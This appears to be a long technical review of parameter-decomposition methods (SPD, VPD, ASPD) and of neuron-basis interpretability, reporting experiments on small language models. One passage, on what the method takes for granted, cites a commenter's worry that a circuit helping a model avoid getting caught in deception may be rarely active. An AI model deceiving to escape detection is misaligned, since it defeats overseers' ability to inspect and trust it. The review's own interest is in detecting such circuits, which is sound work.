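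The last addition is a penalty on how often the network needs a subcomponent. Let S be the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all the token positions in a batch. When every g is 0 or 1, S is the number of positions that need it. The penalty is

L_frequency = the sum over subcomponents of S × log₂(1 + S), divided by the number of positions

The full loss is a weighted sum of five terms. The coefficients here are the ones Bushnaq and colleagues used for a small language model.

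| Term | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L_adversarial | Keeps the output unchanged under the worst masks the search finds | 0.5 |
| L_stochastic | Keeps it unchanged under typical masks, and stops training from stalling early on | 0.5 |
| L_importance | Makes each input need few subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| L_frequency | Separates unrelated jobs that share a subcomponent | 0.0001 |
| L_Δ, the average squared entry of Δ | Keeps the remainder small | 10,000,000 |

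L_importance is now an average over token positions. During training, p falls steadily from 2, which is easier to optimise, to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty at p = 2 but about 0.4 at p = 0.4, so by the end the penalty is close to a count of the subcomponents in use. VPD also replaces SPD's layerwise loss with one that masks a random selection of matrices on each run, which covers more combinations with less compute.

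### Predicting importance in text

Each of SPD's tiny networks takes only one activation as input, so it can't take the surrounding text into account. If the word "bank" occurs twice and activates a subcomponent equally both times, that subcomponent's network has to give both occurrences the same importance, even if only the later one affects the prediction. Christensen and Riggs therefore put a small attention layer in front of these networks. VPD instead uses a single transformer that takes the activations entering every matrix, at every position in the text, and predicts all the importances together.

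This predictor is much larger than the model under study. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, while the matrices it helps to decompose have about 28 million. The worry about powerful encoders in dictionary learning is weaker here because the predictor only sets the lower limits of the masks. If the masks equaled the importances, training could easily match the outputs without finding the network's mechanisms. But the search can restore any piece the predictor marks as unimportant, so the output can't depend on that piece being absent.

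Cao and colleagues are instead concerned that a training signal from the final output has to pass back through every later layer, so they compare the masked matrix's output directly with Wx. They leave out the losses on the sum of the pieces and on ablation, which had mixed effects in their tests on larger models. Each matrix gets a more direct signal, but the training no longer checks that unimportant pieces can be removed in every combination.

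### When complete robustness asks too much

A network that computes in superposition may contain many circuits, or sets of weights that each do one job. Only a few are in use on any input, but the others still add a little noise. Suppose 50 unused circuits each add 0.01 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.01, so that together they cancel. Random masks typically move their total away from zero by about 0.03. But a search could find a mask that removes all the negative contributions and keeps all the positive ones, shifting the output by 0.5.

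Under the strict requirement, all 100 circuits would count as important, which would make the description of this input useless. Bushnaq and colleagues would rather penalise systematic faults, where one set of masks spoils the output on many inputs. In their example, someone removing a model's knowledge of biology would delete the same set of pieces for every input. That set is unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the damage would be limited to that text.

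In evaluation, the search must use the same r values for every text in a batch, so it can't tailor them to the noise in one text. In training, each place in the batch has its own r values, but the text in that place changes at every step.

Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to ablation is enough, but they suggest considering which ablations people are likely to perform and on which inputs. They also concede that the unused circuits are somewhat involved in the computation, so a description that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful. Any claim that a component is unimportant therefore depends on how thoroughly someone searched for a combination of ablations in which it matters.

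### How eight circuits become one piece

A piece can pass all these tests and still combine several jobs, as Gibson's construction in *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) shows. The construction divides the neurons in each layer into blocks, and every input carries codes for two of them, say blocks 3 and 7. The data start in block 3. In the next layer, the codes give every block except 7 a large negative bias, so the ReLU sets the other blocks' outputs to zero and only block 7 receives the data. The data then return to block 3 in the same way and continue to alternate between the two blocks. Each pair of blocks has its own connecting weights and forms a separate circuit. Only one circuit runs on any input, so there is no interference error.

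Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of 21 neurons. The circuits come in groups of eight that share exactly the same starting neurons or the same target neurons. If eight pieces share a read direction v, their sum is

u₁vᵀ + u₂vᵀ + … + u₈vᵀ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₈)vᵀ

which is also a rank-one piece. The network needs the merged piece whenever any of the eight circuits is running. Since only one runs at a time, L_importance is the same whether the eight are merged or separate, and nothing in SPD would favour 64 pieces over eight.

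L_frequency breaks the tie in favor of separate pieces. If each circuit runs at ten positions in a batch, the merged piece has S = 80 and contributes 80 × log₂81, or about 507, before dividing by the number of positions. Eight separate pieces contribute 8 × 10 × log₂11, or about 277, before the same division. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of merging in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to do one job when their activation was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative.

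The same arithmetic can also split what a person would call one mechanism. Suppose a piece writes "animal" when it reads either "cat" or "dog", and the two features' directions are perpendicular. This piece is the sum of a cat piece and a dog piece with the same write direction, and one can remove either without affecting the other's inputs. L_frequency then favours two pieces, even though one general rule might be a better explanation.

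Bushnaq and colleagues chose the formula largely by experiment, but they also give an argument from description length. Storing a piece with limited precision adds a small error each time the network uses it, so a piece the network uses more often must be stored more precisely. If the error per use grows with the square of the rounding error, each doubling of use requires another half bit for every number in the piece.

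### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may need more than one rank or more than one matrix, so subcomponents are only the parts of parameter components. In the SPD toy models, the researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. For VPD they wrote a grouping algorithm based on the description length that Braun and colleagues had proposed for APD:

L = the sum over groups of s × (log₂k + α × rank)

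Here k is the number of groups, and s is the number of positions at which at least one subcomponent in the group has an importance above 0.01.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It usually picks one of the few merges that lower the cost most, with some randomness so it doesn't get stuck. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the cost.

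Consider two subcomponents that the network needs equally often, and let q be the share of one's uses in which the other is also needed. With many groups, merging them lowers the cost if

α < q/(1 − q) × ½log₂k

With 10,000 groups, they merge if α is below about 6.6 when q = 0.5, or below about 60 when q = 0.9. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully.

The algorithm also compares the importances of pieces only at the same position in the text. An induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier, may use its query piece at one position and its key piece at another. The algorithm would then never group them, although neither is useful without the other.

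The masks are also stricter than they need to be, because subcomponents are grouped into components only after training. Two subcomponents of the same component have separate masks during training, although a person would only remove them together. Training might therefore rule out a shorter description that would work once the subcomponents were grouped.

### What the method takes for granted

SPD and VPD assume that networks are modular, meaning that different inputs use different mechanisms. If every input used every mechanism, all the importances would be 1, and masking would give no basis for choosing one split over another. The identity matrix in the toy model comes close to this case.

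A commenter on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the 2026 announcement of VPD, worried that the circuits that matter most for safety may be useful on many tokens. A circuit that helps a model avoid getting caught in a deception might rarely be active on ordinary text but become much more active after later training. Someone pointed out in reply that VPD can find pieces used at nearly every position. The same person conceded that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if every position used all of them, and that nothing in the method favors separating circuits that are always active together.

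The method also relies on low rank and rare use, which Bushnaq and colleagues call proxies for simplicity. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. The ping-pong construction shows one way rank can mislead, and they expect there may be others. A computation that uses only a few weights may also take a long explanation, because the active pieces interact through the network's nonlinear steps.

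## What ablation-based decomposition found in language models

Unlike with the toy models, researchers don't know the correct decomposition of a language model, so they check how closely the pieces reproduce the model's predictions. They then try to describe individual pieces and predict what editing them will do.

### An induction head and two facts about sport

Christensen and Riggs, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD from the toy networks of Bushnaq and colleagues to transformers. They began with a model with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Its input is a string of random tokens in which a special token occurs twice, first at a random position and then at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the special token's first occurrence. The first layer must therefore give each token information about the token before it, and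 the second layer must use that information to find the right token and copy it.

SPD recovered this two-step circuit. It found one subcomponent in each matrix except the second layer's value matrix, where it found 11. That matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens, which takes more than one direction. The subcomponents summed almost exactly to the original weights, and the model's answers barely changed when only the important ones remained. But the first layer's attention pattern differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. The loss covered only the final prediction, so the decomposition could predict correctly without fully reproducing the first layer's attention pattern.

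They then decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of either athlete's subcomponents in the original model made his sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. With the "Woods" direction suppressed, the model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the link from the sport to the athlete remained.

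Two sentences use very few of the directions in activation space, and SPD doesn't constrain what the pieces do in the others. If someone decomposed the three-feature network using only inputs that contain feature 1, a piece that reads (1, 5, 0) and writes w₁ would work perfectly, because feature 2 would always be zero. Removing that piece from the real network would ruin feature 2. Christensen and Riggs tried their edit on 100 synthetic facts, but nothing in the training made it safe on inputs other than the two sentences.

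### A whole model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer transformer with about 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, but not the embedding and unembedding matrices.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive at the end | Used per token position |
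|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million. The 205 subcomponents used at a typical position contain at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the decomposed weights.

VPD can use more pieces than a matrix has dimensions, but overall it used fewer than the maximum of 18,432 that SVD would produce from the same 24 matrices. In the second layer's 768-by-768 query matrix, only 15 subcomponents were alive. Most of what that matrix can do apparently doesn't affect the predictions, at least at the level of accuracy VPD required.

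### What the pieces preserve

To see how much the decomposition lost, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with different masks and measured its loss on new text. They left out the remainders Δ to test the subcomponents alone.

| Pieces kept | Loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | – | 100% |
| All subcomponents, whole | 2.72 | 1% | 82.4% |
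| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 14% | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 26% | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 27% | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 32% | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 36% | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered measures how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss as the decomposed model. The original had a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, so a decomposed model with that loss predicts text about as well as the original did at that point. Small increases in loss reduce this measure sharply because the loss falls slowly late in training. The subcomponents add up to almost exactly the original weights, but the remaining 0.01-nat gap in loss still corresponds to 17.6% of the compute.

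The larger losses come from treating pieces as unimportant. If the importances were perfect, removing every piece with an importance of 0 would change nothing, but it adds 0.23 nats. Keeping those pieces at random strengths adds only 0.13. The "unimportant" pieces therefore still improve the model's predictions when taken together, and a description of a prediction that includes only the 205 important pieces describes a noticeably worse model. Part of this loss occurs because VPD does not train on the sparse masks directly.

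For comparison, the VPD paper cites a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. When its reconstructions replaced the activations of a single layer in GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. VPD recovers a similar share of compute when it decomposes the whole small model. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because the same rise in loss corresponds to losing a larger share of compute in a model that has trained for longer.

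The loss also understates how much the predictions change, since it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. With random masks on a random selection of matrices, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.24, well above the 0.13 rise in loss with all the matrices masked, so some of the changes must have improved the predictions.

### How the pieces fare under the worst masks

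The harder test uses VPD's search for the worst masks, with one set of r values for all 128 texts in the batch.

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the masked model gives the tokens the original predicts about 44% of their original probability, on a geometric average. Text generated under these masks still made some sense. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher than that because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

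VPD's central requirement is that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, and the decomposition clearly fails to meet it here. Some failures of this kind are tolerable, as explained earlier in the discussion of noise in superposition. But noise specific to one text can hardly explain an average of 40.2 over 128 texts with shared r values. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable.

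### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLP layers at once. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active pieces, under three ways of counting them. VPD had an advantage in this comparison, though, because it trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on each layer's activations.

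They therefore trained new transcoders on the final output. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it.

| Method | Rise in loss, clean inputs | Rise in loss, inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
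| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when they are tested the way they were trained, but its performance is much more stable when the test changes. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP layer does should work in either setting, so the large losses when the training and test settings differ suggest that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD is less able to do this because its masked matrices are parts of the original matrices, and their outputs pass through the original nonlinear functions.

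The transcoders also trained on fewer tokens, 500 million compared with the roughly 13 billion that VPD's settings imply. More training might have helped them, but it isn't obvious that it would have removed their dependence on one kind of input.

### Can people say what the pieces do?

Bushnaq and colleagues compared interpretability using intruder detection, in which a language model receives several examples that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders with the usual layer-by-layer training, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

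This result depends on ignoring importances below 0.1. VPD's scores were much lower when those were counted. The cut-off seems fair, since applying it to the masks raises the loss by only 0.01 nats. A high score shows only that the inputs have something in common, and doesn't measure what the piece writes.

VPD did better than transcoders on feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different definition of "alive". The number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is good evidence that the number of subcomponents VPD uses doesn't just depend on how many the researcher provides, although it could still depend on the penalties.

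They also looked for pieces in a small decomposition that matched more than one piece in a larger one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions as a match. 57.0% of transcoder features did, compared with 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. The 2.7% is less impressive than it looks, because even two VPD runs of the same size have an average best match of only about 0.5, so many subcomponents probably don't match even one piece.

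### One attention behaviour across several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but several heads in the second layer of this model attend to recent tokens. One of them puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so it would be natural to call it the "previous-token head".

VPD can describe behaviour that several heads share because it decomposes the query matrix for all the heads together. The matrix outputs 768 numbers, 128 for each of six heads, so the write direction u of a query piece has a section uʰ for each head h. The same is true of the key pieces. The attention score in head h between a token with vector x and an earlier token with vector y is then

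the sum over all pairs of a query piece q and a key piece k of (v_q·x) × (u_qʰ · R u_kʰ) × (v_k·y)

where R is the rotation that the rotary position encoding applies for the distance between the two tokens. The middle factor depends only on the weights, the head and the distance. It shows how strongly a pair of pieces directs attention to tokens at each distance.

One pair stood out because its query piece was important at 96.7% of positions and its key piece at 99.8%, and each was the largest piece in its matrix. In several heads, their middle factor was high at short distances and low or negative at long ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on this average pattern.

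The removal experiment shows that a single rank-one piece controls a behaviour that a head-by-head analysis would have divided among several heads. The spread of a piece's weight across heads shows little by itself, because nearly every query and key piece has some weight in every head, and a direction chosen at random would too.

The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which is important at 16% of positions. Together they direct attention to such tokens further back. Calling the query piece a "previous-token" piece would be too narrow, because its effect depends on which key piece it pairs with.

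Another query piece can activate strongly without being important. It activates on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "there is". Its activation has little effect without a matching key piece to attend to. The detector is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### How the model predicts "her"

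Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances for this one prediction. When the training included worst-case masks, 150 subcomponents remained. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each one influenced the others.

Two routes contributed most to the prediction. One starts at "princess", where pieces in the first MLP layer respond to the word. A value piece in the fourth attention layer reads the result, and an output piece writes it at "lost". Removing that output piece from the original model changes its top prediction to "his", so the piece seems to carry the information that the princess is female. One of the first-layer MLP pieces also responds to unrelated contexts, such as scientific text. The other route starts at "lost", where pieces in the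 third MLP layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

Without the worst-case masks, the same procedure kept just six subcomponents, almost exactly the main pieces of these two routes.

| Masks | Probability of "her", 150 pieces | Probability of "her", 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Only the important pieces | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Others at random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Others at the worst strengths found | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

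The six-piece circuit is easy to understand, but it is more confident in its prediction than the original model, which assigns a probability of 0.586. This is a warning sign, because the circuit leaves out pieces of the original that favour other words and pieces that counteract them. Random masks don't reveal the omission. A 14-piece circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues selected with random masks failed the worst-case test just as badly.

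A similar problem occurs with the prompt "< u , v", after which the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing some second-layer attention pieces from the original model cuts this to 0.015. When only the circuit's important pieces are running, the same removal leaves the probability at about 1. Someone who tested those attention pieces only inside the isolated circuit would conclude that they don't matter.

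Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many methods for finding circuits share this weakness, because these methods keep whatever is enough to produce the right answer. Their own larger circuit is also incomplete, since bad masks lower its probability to 0.443, and they traced only part of it.

For "The prince lost", the circuit had 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess prompt. The small version again had six. When run on the princess prompt with the prince's six pieces, the model predicted "his", which suggests that "his" is the default unless the text indicates a woman.

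### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece really does what its label says, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third MLP layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction v and replaced its write direction, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". With d as the unit-length direction of "o" in the unembedding matrix, the new piece is

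−α d vᵀ

where α sets the size of the edit. The minus sign is there because v·x is negative on emoticons, so the piece adds a positive amount of d.

The edit worked, and Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. The LoRAs learned to produce "o" in the same places while changing other predictions as little as possible. The researchers measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on text in general.

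| LoRA training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA better | Hand edit better |
| 947 | LoRA better | LoRA better |

With enough examples, ordinary training therefore beats the hand edit. The edit needs no training examples of its own, but decomposing the model first took far more text than training either LoRA. Bushnaq and colleagues also call the example cherry-picked, because the model has a few pieces that deal almost exclusively with emoticons. The result is stronger evidence that the label was right than that hand editing is a good way to change models.

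In a follow-up, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* (2026), Goodfire, the company behind VPD, tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German without damaging its English. Training adjusted only the multiplier on a value piece in the fourth layer whose label mentioned only German, and left both of the piece's directions unchanged. The best solutions made the multiplier negative. About four tokens of German were enough to raise the model's loss on German to the level of random guessing while adding less than 0.1 nats to its loss on English. LoRAs on all the matrices needed 32 tokens.

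The post calls this comparison something of a cheat, because the decomposition and the labels had already used plenty of German text. The edits also differed in their side effects. The training objective mistakenly protected only English, and the LoRAs often severely damaged French, Spanish and Italian along with German. An earlier version of the edit, which rescaled 16 pieces mostly labeled as relating to foreign languages in general, did the same. The single-piece edit left French and Spanish almost untouched. It did damage Italian, which revealed that the piece's label was wrong. A closer look at the examples suggested that the piece responds to Italian as well.

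### Decomposing only the inputs of interest

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and most questions concern only part of what the model does. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) adapts VPD to explain a model's behavior on a chosen set of target inputs. The method trains on the target inputs and on ordinary text at the same time. On the target inputs, the search for bad masks can remove any part of the remainder Δ, so the subcomponents have to explain the output by themselves. On ordinary text, Δ always stays whole and can contain every mechanism that the target inputs don't need.

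The ordinary text solves the problem with the piece that reads (1, 5, 0). That piece would disturb inputs containing feature 2, so training favors removing the 5.

They first targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English it mostly predicted "the". The divergence on CSS is still large enough to show that the model loses some of the original's ability there.

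Many of the 1,638 pieces also matter for other text, so removing them all would damage predictions on more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked out pieces that were rarely active outside CSS. Removing these one at a time damaged predictions on CSS but left predictions on other languages unchanged. One piece was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

The other target was a pair of memorised sequences that are very common in Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Decomposing a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings yielded 248 subcomponents. Some mattered for only one of the two sequences. Removing those erased both completions and left predictions on other text nearly unchanged, with divergences below 0.01. Decomposing the model on the two prompts alone, without ordinary text, produced subcomponents whose removal heavily damaged predictions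 on other text.

The researchers then rewired the model by swapping the write directions within two pairs of pieces, one pair in an attention layer and the other in an MLP layer, and adjusting for the sizes of their activations. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in realistic code, and most other predictions barely changed. They tried no other pairs. The training doesn't reward pieces for working after a swap, so the swaps are stronger evidence than the removals that each piece reads and writes what it appears to.

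The number of subcomponents means less in a targeted decomposition than in a full one. For the same two prompts, the targeted decomposition of the four-layer model found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition uses at least 1,708. If two subcomponents are always active together on the target inputs, one can replace both, so narrower data gives fewer and broader subcomponents.

Targeting may also miss duplicates, since the penalty on importance can leave a redundant mechanism in Δ. Removing the mechanism that was found would then affect the original model much less than the isolated circuit. Vigouroux and Sharkey found many cases of this pattern in a toy model they had trained to do the same job twice, which shows that the test can detect duplicates. They found no cases in the Python example but some signs of the pattern in the CSS example. Anyone trying to delete knowledge from a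 model could therefore leave a working copy behind.

### Larger models

As of July 2026, the four-layer model was still the largest that anyone had fully decomposed in this way, according to Vigouroux and Sharkey. In September, Cao and colleagues reported results on much larger models, but they decomposed only one matrix in each: an MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, another in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters.

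Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) learns the weight pieces together with a dictionary of features for the residual stream. Each piece has its own feature and is used only when that feature is active. On average, 32 features are active per token. On the Gemma matrix, ASPD scored 0.62 on intruder detection, while VPD scored 0.20, the same as random guessing. VPD's pieces also overlapped much more in the tokens that activated them.

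VPD may trail ASPD partly because it is trained only on the final output. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output improved VPD's results, although ASPD remained ahead. Poor settings may also contribute, because Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD usually needs extensive tuning for each new model.

ASPD drops VPD's losses on ablation and on the sum of the pieces, so a high interpretability score doesn't show that its pieces are the original model's mechanisms. Cao and colleagues offer some evidence that they can be. In GPT-2 Small, ASPD found pieces for several known steps of indirect object identification, including one that detects a repeated name and another that continues an earlier pattern. Both feed a later head that, according to previous work, steers the model away from the repeated name.

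## The network's own neurons as the basis

The methods described so far replace the network's own units with directions that a researcher computes or trains. But an MLP layer already has a set of directions, its neurons. Researchers largely gave up reading them one by one because so many seemed to have several unrelated functions. In 2026 several groups argued that this was a mistake.

### Why neurons are a privileged basis

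Leaving out bias terms, an MLP layer with n neurons computes

MLP(x) = σ(r₁·x)w₁ + σ(r₂·x)w₂ + … + σ(rₙ·x)wₙ

where rᵢ and wᵢ are the read and write directions of neuron i, and σ is the nonlinear function. A transcoder has the same form but only approximates the layer, whereas this sum is exact and needs no training.

If we insert an invertible matrix R and its inverse on either side of the nonlinear function, the layer becomes

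W_out R⁻¹ σ(R W_in x)

In general, this matches the original only if applying R before σ has the same effect as applying it afterwards. For the ReLU, that limits R to reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number. Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1, so that the ReLU gives (1, 0). If R rotates the values by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

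The neuron axes of an MLP layer are a natural place to look for meaning, unlike the axes of the residual stream. But a network can depend on its neuron axes and still use each neuron for several features.

Many current language models use a variant called SwiGLU, in which a neuron has two read directions, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Because u·x can be positive or negative, the neuron can strongly add or subtract its write direction. Researchers therefore often describe the two signs, or poles, of a neuron separately.

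### The older case against reading neurons

The best-known examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Elhage and colleagues then used toy models to show that small networks do store features this way, although they thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

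Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues had a person score the neurons of their one-layer transformer on a 14-point scale, the median neuron got zero, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that if describing a neuron takes a list of unrelated concepts, it is hard to combine neurons into a circuit that anyone can follow.

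*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further objections from the literature. The way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and single facts seem to involve many neurons at once.

### Rereading the classic examples

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the people behind the original examples, withdrew them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that both InceptionV1 cases were misreadings. The essay is presented as an informal working hypothesis. The journalist 高 (2026) describes how the neurons were reinterpreted in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Researchers used to interpret a vision neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible. The training set contains many cats and dogs, so the generated images tended to include whiskers and fur whether or not the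 neuron needed them to activate. Cammarata's team generated images that activated the neuron more like real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed it.

On this reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat activate it, and round shapes suppress it. The "dog" neurons in the car circuit detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. Cammarata also reports that no later neuron uses the combination that supposedly hid the car, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

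A label as broad as "V shape" is easy to fit to a set of images after the fact, so the label's ability to also explain what suppresses the neuron is better evidence for it. Storing a feature in a combination of neurons is useful only if something later recovers it, so the lack of anything that does is stronger evidence against the idea that the feature is hidden in such a combination.

Cammarata then retrained versions of the network with architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, up from almost none. This shows that a network of that size can do the task without tangled neurons. The original network may still have had them, and Cammarata says that its architecture still produces messy deep layers.

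In another experiment, researchers shrank a layer of the original architecture from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, this should have produced a lot of it. Instead, according to 高, all ten neurons were interpretable and covered broader categories. One responded to curves and rings, combining the roles of ten detectors for curves at different angles. But in the toy models, superposition helps only when features are rare, and curves appear in almost every photograph, so the theory may predict merging here too.

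*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), however, found that sparse autoencoders could split some of the same network's polysemantic neurons into features with more consistent meanings. Cammarata's essay, as 高 reports it, found that autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the neurons did. Both results could hold if they concern different neurons, but they do not support the same general conclusion.

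For language models, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. These numbers come from preliminary audits, and they change with how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. The estimates also rely heavily on the idea of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires neighbouring ones during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history helps explain the neuron, but predicting when it fires still requires a full list of what it detects.

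### Sparsity, roles and predictions

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass, and the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would be an increase of 0.058 nats, which raises perplexity by about 6%. Keeping only VPD's important pieces raised the loss of its four-layer model by about 8.5%, but that also removed pieces of the attention matrices.

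Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, then tested how much a model could predict from the descriptions alone.

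| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with simulated ones | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from deleting it |
| Write text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a 10-billion-token corpus |

Random text is an easy comparison because a loose label such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing. The text-writing test is more convincing because the descriptions led to inputs beyond anything in the data.

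None of the three tests shows that neurons are better than other directions, which would require a comparison with another basis. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline in their analysis of what neurons do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are a learned basis. They also used gradients to trace circuits made of neurons. If a learned dictionary is no sparser than neurons, its reconstruction error needs another justification, such as clearer meanings.

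### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can still have a single function if it adds the same thing each time. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

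They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This answers a narrower question than the original objection raised. A neuron always writes along one fixed direction, and the test checks whether that direction combines unrelated concepts. The "John" neuron would pass despite its two unrelated triggers, so the low rate is reassuring about what a neuron does to the output but not about predicting when it will fire.

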